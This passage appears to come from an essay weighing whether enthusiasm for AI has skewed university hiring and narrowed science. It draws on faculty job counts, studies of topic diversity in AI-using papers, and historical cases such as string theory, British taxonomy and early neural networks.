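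Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* reports 588 posts at 311 institutions for 2026. AI's share had risen to 29 per cent, the highest ever. The recruitment site does not name its source, but its categories match Wills's. Its claim that nearly half of the posts were related to AI is correct only if one includes the 21 per cent in computer security.

| Posts advertised | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
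|---|---|---|---|
| AI, data mining and machine learning | about 182 | about 171 | −6% |
| Other computer science | about 683 | about 417 | −39% |
| Total | 865 | 588 | −32% |

AI's share of posts reached a record even though the number of AI posts fell slightly, because universities cut computer science hiring by a third and protected AI from most of the cut. If AI had kept its earlier share of 21 per cent, it would have had about 123 posts in 2026. The other specialisms therefore lost at most 47 posts to AI, out of a total loss of 266.

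Even 47 may be too high, because departments need staff to teach AI to undergraduates, and some would have moved posts towards it without exaggerated hopes. Wills also warns that an advertisement does not always lead to an appointment in the advertised area. But the losers are clearly people who study subjects such as programming languages, databases or graphics, and who apply to the same departments as AI specialists.

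### A theme that administrators will approve

Outside computer science, AI can help a department hire when it otherwise could not. Harvard announced a hiring freeze in March 2025. A year later, David Johnston, its dean of science, told his department heads that they had one chance to get new posts within the next year. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026) report in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* that his division had to propose about five posts with a "coherent intellectual thread". Johnston suggested AI, and the division got permission for five and a half posts.

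The dean's email is rare direct evidence for premise 2, that expectations affect which fields get posts. He argued from results, writing that AI would have a large effect on science. He also wrote that the proposal should be persuasive because the university's leaders were putting a lot of effort into AI. No senior administrator had told him to choose AI.

Two of the posts are in statistics, one is in the life sciences, one combines quantum science with AI, and the fifth covers landscape ecology, remote sensing and conservation. An ecologist who makes serious use of AI may therefore get a permanent job at Harvard because of the enthusiasm for AI.

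In the short run, these posts add to hiring in the science departments, which might have had none under the freeze. They do not necessarily add to hiring across Harvard, because the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which also employs historians and economists, is paying for them from its own funds. Other divisions may have lost posts if the Faculty had room for only a few appointments, but nobody has lost one if it would otherwise have kept the money. It has not published a list of the requests it refused.

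Avi Loeb, an astronomer at Harvard, objected that AI was changing too fast to justify appointments that last for decades, and advised waiting a few years. The case for waiting is strong for posts tied to a particular technique, but weaker for a good statistician or ecologist, who can learn new methods when old ones go out of date.

In July 2020 the University of Florida announced that it would recruit 100 more academics to work on AI across its colleges, having recently added 500 in all disciplines. A university that is expanding can add 100 AI posts without reducing the number of historians or chemists.

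Florida's appointments included Cameron Buckner, who took up a chair in the philosophy of AI in 2024. Philosophy has few jobs, yet *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) found that more than a dozen departments were looking for AI specialists that autumn. Joshua Thurow, who chairs a department in Texas, said that many departments struggled to get any post approved and wanted something that would excite administrators. He said he had never seen one area dominate philosophy hiring so much.

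Some of these jobs will go to people who would have called themselves philosophers of mind or of science ten years ago. For them, AI is partly a new label for old questions about thought and knowledge. Someone who works on medieval logic can't relabel their research this way. They lose a chance at a job if the department would otherwise have opened the post to any specialty, but they lose nothing if the administration would not have approved the post without AI.

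Students also want these courses. Buckner says his department easily fills its class on ethics, data and technology, and a university that hires to meet this demand is not just following hype.

### The pull of industry

AI departments also have trouble keeping people. *The AI Index 2024 Annual Report* (Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that in 2011 about 41 per cent of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry and 42 per cent into universities. By 2022 the figures were 71 and 20 per cent. Companies pay far more, and they have computers that few universities can afford.

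A company can also hire much of a laboratory's staff at once, as Uber did in 2015 when it recruited about 40 people from the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University to work on driverless cars. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied North American universities whose AI professors left for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities later founded fewer AI firms and raised less money for them, which suggests that losing the professors harmed the students' training.

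Philosophers are now leaving too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have hired some. Buckner told Palmer that technology companies had recruited half of his friends in the field.

These departures make advertisements a poor guide to how many AI researchers universities have. A department may advertise the same AI post twice in five years because the first person left, and a count of advertisements would record two new posts. If the department replaced a botany post with this one, it may have neither a botanist nor an AI specialist for part of those five years.

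Competition with companies also makes AI posts more expensive. Academic Jobs puts the salary premium for AI professors at 20 to 30 per cent over other computer scientists. At 25 per cent, four AI professors cost as much as five others. A university with a fixed salary budget therefore loses one post for every four it moves to AI, which a comparison of job titles would not show.

### String theory and fashion in hiring

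Physicists argued about fashion in hiring long before the current enthusiasm for AI. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings instead of points, and its supporters hope it will unite gravity with the other forces. From the mid-1980s it attracted many of the most talented young theorists. Nobody has confirmed it by experiment, because the strings would be too small for any existing machine to detect.

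Two 2006 books, Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* and Peter Woit's *Not Even Wrong*, accused physics departments of committing too heavily to string theory. Smolin wrote that in 15 years American research universities had given only three assistant professorships to people with other approaches to quantum gravity, all in one research group. He had an interest in the matter because he worked on one of those approaches. Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, had counted 22 tenured particle theorists at six leading American departments who had earned their doctorates after 1981, and 20 of them worked on string theory.

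Smolin argued that this concentration sustained itself. String theorists sat on the committees that judged young theorists, and students who wanted a career could see that string theory was the safe choice. With no experiment to settle the matter, senior colleagues' opinions counted for more than in most sciences.

Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, replied in a 2007 review, *All Strung Out?*, that physicists had chosen string theory for its results. For example, it had explained the entropy of certain black holes, and in 1997 it led to the discovery of an unexpected equivalence between a theory with gravity and one without. On this view, the rival approaches had produced less, so it was reasonable to hire fewer people who worked on them.

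Smolin's and Polchinski's explanations both predict that string theorists would get most of the jobs, so we cannot use the counts of posts to choose between them. The counts also cover a small and unusually prestigious part of physics. Twenty posts in particle theory are not evidence about condensed-matter physics, which employs many more people. As with the genome project, the fields most likely to have lost out were those closest to the favoured one.

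Later hiring suggests that the fashion for string theory was less permanent than Smolin feared. The physicist Erich Poppitz counted new posts listed on a job-rumour website and found that string theorists got a smaller share of them in the late 2000s, as departments prepared for results from the Large Hadron Collider. String theorists who already had permanent posts stayed, but many applied their mathematics to other problems, such as quantum information, so hiring them for decades did not always commit a department to string theory for that long.

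Unlike string theory, AI can usually be tested. A chemist who hires an AI specialist to design catalysts will know within a few years whether the catalysts are any good, so a mistake should become obvious sooner than it would in string theory. A self-sustaining fashion is more likely where AI research has no such test, or where the only people judging it owe their jobs to it.

### Students leave computer science

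Universities also hire to teach, and enthusiasm for AI has begun to harm computer science in this respect. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 per cent. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so other subjects gained students.

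Computer science enrolment has fallen sharply in some departments after earlier growth. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 the following year. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 final-year computer science students but only 34 in the year below.

ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) links the decline to slower hiring of junior software developers. Students who expect AI to write most software have less reason to spend four years learning to write it. They may be wrong about the jobs, but this expectation is moving them away from computer science. Similar expectations lead administrators to approve AI posts.

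American universities depend heavily on student fees, so falling enrolment in computer science weakens the case for new posts in the field. This fall may explain part of the drop in job advertisements since 2024, though federal grant cuts and general hiring freezes happened at the same time. If enrolment keeps falling, universities may have money for the subjects that students now prefer. That could take years, because universities must keep paying the computer scientists to whom they gave permanent posts during the boom.

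## Whether science is studying fewer things

Scientists can abandon a research topic without any change appearing in budgets or job advertisements. Suppose the only oncologist studying a rare tumour switches to training AI models on breast scans, because hospitals hold millions of these scans. She keeps her post, and her funder still records her grant as cancer research, but nobody is now studying the rare tumour. If many scientists make similar choices, the result is narrowing, a fall in the range of topics that scientists collectively study.

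### Measuring the range of AI research

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for narrowing in 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. It excludes computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods as well as use them.

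Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. They first trained it on examples from eight AI journals and conferences, then used its results to find other journals full of AI papers and trained it again on those. Experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, and the model scored 0.875, where 1 means flagging every AI paper and nothing else. It found 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

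A second model turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, found the centre of the group and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

range = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of all 1,000. They did the same for 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The median range of the AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller than that of the other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

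They also measured engagement, meaning how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. If n papers cite it, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if k of those pairs contain a citation,

engagement = 2k / n(n − 1)

Ten papers form 45 pairs, so 9 citations among them mean engagement of 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower when the earlier work was an AI paper, or about 7 citations instead of 9 in this example.

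Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner.

### What else could produce these figures

The 4.63 per cent is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a fall over time. AI papers can cover less ground than other papers without science as a whole covering less. Science narrows only if the people who wrote the AI papers would otherwise have studied more varied subjects. Even then, the effect on all six disciplines must have been small while AI papers made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

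The measure also depends on one paper in each sample, the one farthest from the centre. But a second measure, which falls when papers are concentrated in a few areas, was lower for AI papers too, so a few outliers do not explain the result.

Shared vocabulary might explain some of the apparent narrowing. A Google DeepMind employee pointed out, in a comment on the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, that AI papers share terms such as "neural network". The model that assigns coordinates may therefore place an AI paper about glaciers close to one about kidneys. Deleting the AI terms before measuring the distances would show how much this matters.

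The same commenter suggested that the areas where AI works may be narrower to begin with. Hao and colleagues partly address this by sorting topics into ten tiers by how much data each seemed to have. Within each tier, AI papers still covered a narrower range than other papers.

Another reader of the newsletter objected to the definition of AI. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old, is among the most common methods in the AI papers. The results may therefore describe data-heavy research in general as much as AI. They also come mostly from papers written before chatbots existed. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in papers published since 2023, but they call that evidence preliminary.

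A more serious problem with the career figures is that able scientists may be more likely to take up AI. To test this, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in their third year with 1,926 who had similar citation counts until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61 per cent more papers a year and received 24.45 per cent more citations. In the raw comparison they had about 200 per cent more papers and nearly 400 per cent more citations, so most of that advantage probably comes from differences in who chooses AI. Some of the remaining gap may too, because scientists with similar early citation counts can still differ in ambition or in the quality of their laboratories.

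The way AI users are counted may also exaggerate the raw gap. If a single AI paper makes someone an "AI user", scientists who publish more are more likely to qualify. If each paper has a 1 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with 10 papers has about a 10 per cent chance of being counted as an AI user, and one with 50 has about a 40 per cent chance, even if AI helps neither of them.

Engagement may be low because the scientists work in different fields. A radiologist and a geologist, for example, may both cite a paper on image recognition but have no reason to cite each other. Papers that cite an AI paper span a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than papers that cite other work. The DeepMind employee took this as a sign that AI tools widen science, and gave AlphaFold as an example. A study partly funded by DeepMind found that AlphaFold made it easier to work out protein structures in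 less-studied areas.

Hao and colleagues suspect duplication instead. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes their idea of "lonely crowds", in which many groups work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. Hao and colleagues looked at pairs of papers that cited the same work. The closest pairs that did not cite each other were 76.51 per cent closer together than the closest pairs that did. But about ten times as many pairs did not cite each other, and the closest pairs in a larger group tend to be closer anyway.

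The supply of data seems to have influenced where scientists adopted AI more than hype did. Hao and colleagues used 31 million funding acknowledgements to see which topics funders favoured for AI work, and found almost no relation to where scientists had adopted it. The correlation between a topic's use of AI and its apparent supply of data was stronger, rising from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They judged the supply of data by how often papers used words such as "dataset", which is a crude measure. Still, the oncologist in the example is more likely to have been drawn by the available scans than by a call for proposals.

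### Using AI and mentioning it

In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) tried to separate works that use AI as a research method from those that only mention it, such as an essay about chatbots in schools. They covered 227 million works from 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities. A language model copied the sentences about methods from each abstract, then listed the methods and marked each one as AI or not. Among works that reported any method in 2024, AI's share ranged from 2.8 per cent in the social sciences and humanities to 10.7 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering.

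AI papers were more concentrated in a few topics than other papers were. In most fields, the five biggest topics in AI work made up about 20 percentage points more of the AI papers than the five biggest topics in other work made up of the other papers. Part of this gap could come from the topic catalogue, if it has headings such as "machine learning in medicine" that group AI papers on many different diseases.

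Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI works were more likely to be cited soon after publication, and in many fields more likely to be retracted. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI works, compared with 0.44 per 1,000 works that used other methods. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI works had the highest retraction rate in only 4 of 17 fields. In fields where AI works are retracted more often, their extra citations are weak evidence that they are better research.

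### Grant proposals that resemble earlier grants

A researcher can also use AI to write a proposal for a project unrelated to AI. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this use of AI in about 131,000 awards from NSF and NIH and 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities. They used the words in each abstract to estimate how much of it a language model had written or edited, comparing them with the words in abstracts from 2021 and in versions of those 2021 abstracts that a language model had rewritten.

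They then measured how much each project differed from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the projects from least to most distinctive. When researchers relied more on language models, their proposals were less distinctive. The difference in rank between fairly low and fairly high use was about 5 places out of 100 for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards.

This analysis avoids one weakness of the career figures by comparing each researcher only with herself. It does not show that the language model caused the difference, since a researcher may use it only for her more routine proposals. Changes in style alone probably do not explain the difference, because when Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts' average distance from earlier grants hardly changed. But drafting a new proposal with a chatbot is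 a different task from rewriting a finished one, and the chatbot may suggest ideas as well as phrases.

At NIH, proposals with fairly high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded and were followed by about 5 per cent more publications, though not by clearly more highly cited ones. At NSF, neither funding success nor output differed detectably. If NIH reviewers reward proposals that look familiar, other applicants have a reason to copy those proposals.

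All three studies find that work involving AI is more clustered or more conventional than other work, and that it often brings professional rewards. But they count different things as AI. A soil scientist who polishes a proposal with a chatbot may count as an AI user in Qian and colleagues' study but not in the other two. Hao and colleagues infer from the clustering that AI draws scientists towards established problems, while Castro-Torres and colleagues think it occurs because most fields have found only a few uses for AI so far. If the second explanation is right, AI research should become less clustered as scientists find more uses.

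### Has the range fallen over time?

Unlike those comparisons, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the range of a whole discipline from year to year, using 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. It scores pairs of papers by how much their technical vocabulary overlaps, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none.

| Discipline | Diversity of topics, 2015–2025 |
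|---|---|
| Physics | almost flat |
| Mathematics | almost flat |
| Computer science | steady fall, slightly slower since 2021 |
| Health and life sciences | apparent fall, faster after 2022, but mostly due to formatting |

Biomedical journals had begun to print more standard text about licences, data and authors' roles, which made papers look more alike. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these stock phrases, most of the fall in variety disappeared. In computer science the fall was real, but it began well before ChatGPT, as researchers concentrated on deep learning. Computer science has narrowed most clearly, which fits the pattern in hiring, where posts went to AI specialists rather than specialists in databases or graphics.

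This is the best evidence against a general narrowing, but it could miss the loss of a small field. If a topic such as lichens accounts for one paper in 1,000, it appears in only about one pair of papers in 500, so its disappearance would barely change the average.

Papers that use AI can also be unusually original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined more than a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. To count as creative, a paper had to be both novel and highly cited, so AI's popularity may account for some of the advantage. Papers that applied ready-made AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways, but were less likely to introduce new concepts.

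Research can narrow overall even when individual papers are original. If 500 chemists each combine their subject with the same kind of neural network, every paper may join two areas that had rarely been combined, while the 500 together cover fewer topics than before. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) found that individual papers had become more concentrated in topic as teams grew, but specialised papers can still cover a wide range together if the teams choose different specialties.

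Better AI may also change the pattern. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work on well-understood subjects, so scientists do more incremental research. In the same models, scientists turn to more novel questions once AI is capable enough. Hao and colleagues' data end in early 2025, before AI began solving famous open problems, so the data may cover only the first of these stages.

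It is also unclear how much harm narrowing does. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no relation between a subfield's range and either its citations or how far its papers changed the direction of later work. They concluded that variety does no harm and probably helps. But the same result means that narrower subfields did no worse on those measures.

### Monocultures

Two years before these studies, Messeri and Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could create scientific monocultures. Farmers who all plant the same crop get good harvests until a disease kills it. Scientists who all rely on one approach may likewise share its errors.

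Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, described two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favour questions and methods that suit AI. Some psychologists, for example, have proposed replacing human volunteers with chatbots that answer questionnaires. If this became normal, psychologists would run more studies of what people say and fewer of what they do. In a monoculture of knowers, scientists treat AI as a neutral observer, although its answers reflect the outlook of its developers and of the people whose writing it learned from.

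Researchers would find it hard to notice that their field was asking fewer kinds of questions or using fewer methods. A psychologist who uses a chatbot to test thousands of hypotheses in an afternoon may believe she is exploring every possibility, when she is exploring only the ones a chatbot can test. Messeri and Crockett call this the illusion of exploratory breadth. Counting topics might not reveal the narrowing either, since ecologists could go on studying every species they studied before while all using the same method.

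So far, AI has not replaced older methods even in research that uses it. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in most fields, between a third and a half of works using AI also reported linear models, the standard tools of conventional statistics, compared with about a quarter of works using only non-AI methods.

Even scholars who criticise AI may be giving it too much of their time. In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, Nafus (2026) counted 1,389 sessions and talks at a Seattle meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science, whose members study how science and technology affect society, and found that 329 (24 per cent) were about AI. Nafus, an anthropologist who used to work in an AI laboratory at Intel, thought many of the talks were good, but she complained that they left less time for other technologies and that funders encouraged this by reserving money for AI. She also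 suspected that scholars now had to relabel their real interests as work on AI to get jobs.

One meeting is weak evidence of displacement. Nafus had no earlier count to compare it with, and she could not say which subjects had lost out. A quarter may even be a reasonable share for a discipline that studies technology, when more than a billion people are starting to use a new one. But counts of AI methods leave out research on AI's effects, so this kind of narrowing could go further than the large studies suggest.

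### A feedback loop

Narrowing would matter more if it reinforced itself. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026), in the journal *Communications Psychology*, proposed a feedback loop in which research that suits AI brings rewards, the rewards attract more researchers, and other questions get less attention. Zhao (2026) reported in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that Hao and colleagues offered a similar explanation that begins with data.

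| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Scientists build large datasets for popular problems | Individual cases, such as the protein archive behind AlphaFold |
| 2. Plentiful data attract AI users | A moderate correlation, which has grown |
| 3. AI users publish more and receive more citations | Good, but the gain is modest among similar scientists |
| 4. Funders and universities favour work that suits AI | Mixed: some hiring supports it, but funding did not predict where AI spread |
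| 5. Other researchers move to the same problems | Weak: AI papers cluster, but few studies follow the people |
| 6. The new work produces more data, and the loop begins again | Almost none |

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Changing topic is hard for researchers, and Qian and colleagues found that those who relied more on language models had mostly stayed within their own lines of work. The people crowding into popular topics may be new doctoral students rather than established scientists who have switched, in which case the range of topics studied would still narrow, but more slowly.

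If the whole loop were already strong, the range of topics should be shrinking faster and faster. Bekkerman and colleagues found no such pattern in physics or mathematics, and in computer science the decline has slowed, so either the loop is weak or it has not had time to take effect.

### A protected share for research without AI

Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden suggested that funders protect a share of their money for projects that do not use AI. The best argument for this is that separate methods make separate mistakes. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

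σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Ten independent studies can give a better answer than 1,000 studies that share an AI model's blind spots. The variance is 0.1σ² for the ten, where ρ is 0, and about 0.2σ² for the 1,000 if ρ is 0.2.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) builds a fuller model on this idea, in which AI increases the number of studies but makes their errors more alike and leads scientists to publish fewer negative results. The best share of AI is between none and all, and it is lower in mature fields, which already have plenty of studies and gain little from more. These conclusions depend on assumed values, such as an 85 per cent chance that a negative result goes unpublished under full automation, compared with 75 per cent for human research. But if the model is roughly right, a single protected share for every field would be too large for some and too small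 for others.

Funders would also struggle to decide what counts as a project without AI. Trained coders working for Castro-Torres and colleagues agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a method was AI. Abstracts often leave out AI methods. In a sample of about 348,000 articles from one journal, 2.1 per cent showed the use of AI methods in the abstract and 7.6 per cent in the full text. An applicant who wanted the protected money could therefore leave AI out of the summary, while a historian who disclosed using software to transcribe old letters might lose it.

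Reserving half of research funding for work outside AI might change very little at present. AI projects made up 15.9 per cent of NIH's portfolio in 2025, so such a rule would have no effect there until AI's share had more than tripled. The rule would still be a form of insurance, because by then the scientists who knew the older methods might be hard to replace.

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, opposes pushing scientists away from data-heavy research. He told Zhao that it would be better to build larger datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. This could widen the range of topics studied, but it would do nothing to preserve methods that work without much data. Some subjects, such as the history of a city whose archives burned, will never have much data.

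A funder could reserve money for topics with little data and let applicants choose their methods. An oncologist who had stopped studying a rare tumour could then return to it and use AI wherever it helped. Reviewers would still have to judge which topics deserved the money, since some have little data only because few people need the answer.

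## Whether neglected fields recover

A funder that regrets cutting a field can restore the money within a year. The research may take far longer to restart, and premise 4 depends partly on how long that takes. If botanists could rebuild their subject in three years, even a decade of overspending on AI would do botany little lasting harm.

### What disappears when the money stops

| What a field loses | How to replace it | Time needed |
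|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Train more, while someone who knows the work can still teach it | About 13 years |
| Facilities | Build new ones | Often 10 years or more |
| Collections | Collect again, where possible | Decades, or never |
| Long data series | Start measuring again | The gap is permanent |

The estimate of 13 years is based on a British student spending three years on a first degree, one on a Master's, four on a doctorate and five as a research fellow before becoming a lecturer. Facilities can take about as long to build. The European laboratory CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, even though the tunnel already existed. The United States has never replaced the Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in 1993.

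Collections matter partly for uses that nobody foresaw. In 1967 the ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared peregrine eggs collected over many decades and found that the shells had become thinner in the late 1940s, soon after the pesticide DDT came into use. His comparison relied on eggs from before that time, which no later grant could have replaced.

A data series can still be useful despite a gap. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and budget cuts interrupted the measurements for a few months in 1964. Those readings are lost, but he still had his instruments, and the record became the best-known evidence that the gas was accumulating in the atmosphere.

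With people, the depth of a cut can matter more than its length, because experts train their own successors. Suppose each expert trains one person every seven years who stays in the field, and ignore retirements. The number of experts then doubles every seven years:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/7)

A field that falls from 40 experts to 20 needs 7 years to recover, and one that falls to 4 needs about 23. A field that loses all its experts has nobody left to train new ones and must recruit from abroad.

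### Taxonomy after molecular biology

Taxonomy, the describing and naming of species, lost standing when biologists turned to molecules in the 1950s. The best-known account of the dispute between traditional and molecular biologists is *Naturalist*, the 1994 memoir of Edward O. Wilson, who studied ants at Harvard. Wilson recalled that James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, regarded traditional biologists as stamp collectors. When Wilson suggested that their department hire an ecologist, Watson replied that anyone who did so was out of his mind. Wilson took part in the dispute and wrote about it more than 30 years later, so his memoir is better evidence of contempt for traditional biology than of taxonomists losing posts.

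Britain has more detailed figures on the losses in systematic biology, because a House of Lords committee investigated the field three times. Lord Dainton, a chemist, chaired the first inquiry. He told the House that spending on the field had fallen during the 1980s, while government spending on basic research grew by 28 per cent in real terms (Hansard, 1992). Universities had halved the share of time they spent teaching it to undergraduates. They had appointed hardly any young specialists, and the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew had needed to recruit from overseas.

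Dainton blamed reviewers who saw taxonomic work as "comparatively unoriginal", but he also blamed its low cost. Universities spent their own money on subjects that brought in large outside grants, and taxonomists did not need large grants. Several research councils and departments shared responsibility for taxonomy, so none of them regularly checked on it.

He thought a rescue would be quick and cheap. His committee asked for an extra £1 million a year for research over five years, and £0.5 million a year for collections. The Natural Environment Research Council then ran a training scheme from 1994 to 1998, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, ran a biodiversity programme from 1993 to 2002. Both had some success. *Systematics and Taxonomy*, the report of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's third inquiry in 2008, quotes a witness who said that many of the council's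 trainees were by then working in research groups.

The decline continued anyway. A second inquiry, in 2002, found the field in crisis. The Royal Society complained in its *Comments on the Government’s response to the House of Lords report* (2003) that recent funding increases had not repaired the damage from ten years of underfunding. In 2008 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee found that CAB International, which helps farmers deal with pests and diseases, had almost stopped employing taxonomists. These findings come from the committee's *Health of the Discipline in the UK*.

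| Taxonomists at CAB International | 1992 | 2002 | 2008 | 2011 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Insects and spiders | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nematodes and other parasites | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bacteria | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Witnesses told the committee that British universities had no lichen taxonomists left and that the country had only a handful of specialists in larger fungi. A deep-sea research group in Southampton relied on five experts, but three had retired and another soon would.

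The evidence is limited because nobody had counted Britain's taxonomists for more than ten years, and many of the witnesses were taxonomists or depended on their work. Amateurs still knew birds and butterflies very well. Biologists who used DNA to work out how species are related were doing well because research councils paid for that work. Molecular biology therefore hurt one part of taxonomy but brought new methods and money to another.

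The decline also had other causes. The Natural History Museum told the committee that describing species fitted badly with competitive grants, which favour projects that test a hypothesis. The Systematics Association argued that recent changes in academic life had damaged every discipline that relies on long-term research.

Taxonomists abroad made up for part of the loss. In a rough ranking of countries by new animal species described, the committee put Brazil second, China fourth and Britain tenth. In 2011 Lucas Joppa, David Roberts and Stuart Pimm reported that the number of people describing new species had been growing in groups such as spiders, amphibians and flowering plants. Someone in Brazil can describe a Brazilian spider at least as well as a visitor from London. But expertise abroad does not help a British conservationist who needs someone to identify the fungi in a local wood.

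Dainton therefore underestimated how hard the rescue would be, at least for small specialisms such as the study of fungi and lichens. Nobody tested whether a large and permanent increase in funding would have worked. The schemes of the 1990s trained people for a few years and then stopped, and universities had no new reason to give them permanent posts.

### Whole-animal research in Britain

British pharmacologists dealt with a similar shortage more successfully. They need to know what a drug does in a living animal, because a compound that works on cells in a dish may fail in the body or damage another organ. Research on living animals requires practical skills such as anaesthesia and surgery, which students have to learn in person. A survey in 2004 found that fewer than 2 per cent of British graduates in relevant subjects had received any such teaching. A quarter of the academics qualified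 to provide it were due to retire within five years.

That year the drug companies AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer put £4 million into an Integrative Pharmacology Fund. Research councils and other public bodies added money for the same purpose, bringing the total to £22 million. Lowe, Collis and colleagues (2016), in *An evaluation of the Integrative Pharmacology Fund*, counted what the fund had supported.

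| Supported by the fund and its partners | Number |
|---|---|
| Master's students | 106 |
| Doctoral studentships | 102 |
| Lectureships | 12 |
| Academic fellowships | 8 |
| Grants for preliminary experiments | 12 |

Much of the money went to four centres, spread over six universities. They had planned to train 270 undergraduates and trained 640.

The 2004 survey predicted the loss of 56 teaching staff. The fund led to the appointment of 21 academics, at least 15 of whom still taught these skills in Britain at the time of the evaluation, so it replaced between a quarter and two-fifths of the predicted loss. The actual gap was smaller, because some academics kept teaching after they retired. Staff at the centres said the cost of the courses now limited teaching more than a lack of teachers did. Two Master's courses had already closed for lack of money.

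The £22 million comes to about £1 million for each new academic, although it also paid to train more than 200 postgraduates. Rebuilding even part of a small field was expensive and took roughly a decade.

Several facts weaken the result a little. Collis helped run the fund for Pfizer before he helped evaluate it. The team contacted 70 former students, but only 25 completed the questionnaire, and 14 of those still used the skills in their jobs. In 2015 the drug industry's trade association stopped listing some of these skills as a high priority, but drug companies had been closing British laboratories, which put experienced people on the job market. The shortage may therefore have eased partly because demand fell.

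Molecular biology had drawn students away from work with living animals, but it later increased the demand for that work. As the British Pharmacological Society's *What’s next for UK in vivo education and training?* (2016) explains, researchers who altered a gene in a mouse needed someone who could find out what the change did to the animal. AI could likewise increase the demand for work in some experimental fields, since its predictions need testing.

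The pharmacologists had two advantages over the taxonomists. Their subject had rich customers who noticed the shortage, and they acted while three-quarters of the qualified teachers were still years from retirement. CAB International had already lost three-quarters of its taxonomists by the time of the second Lords inquiry. The pharmacologists also spent part of the money on permanent posts.

### Neural networks after 1969

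AI has been a neglected field too. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, a basic perceptron works like this:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ, but no adjustment can make this perceptron output 1 only when exactly one input is on. If it outputs 1 for either input alone, w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. If it outputs 0 when both inputs are off, θ cannot be negative. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the perceptron also outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

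Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this limit, and much more general ones, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a layer between input and output removes the first limit, but researchers at the time had no widely known way to train such a network. According to the usual story, the book ended research on neural networks, and funders gave their money to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for the computer to follow. Neural network research revived in 1986, when researchers popularised backpropagation as a way to train several layers.

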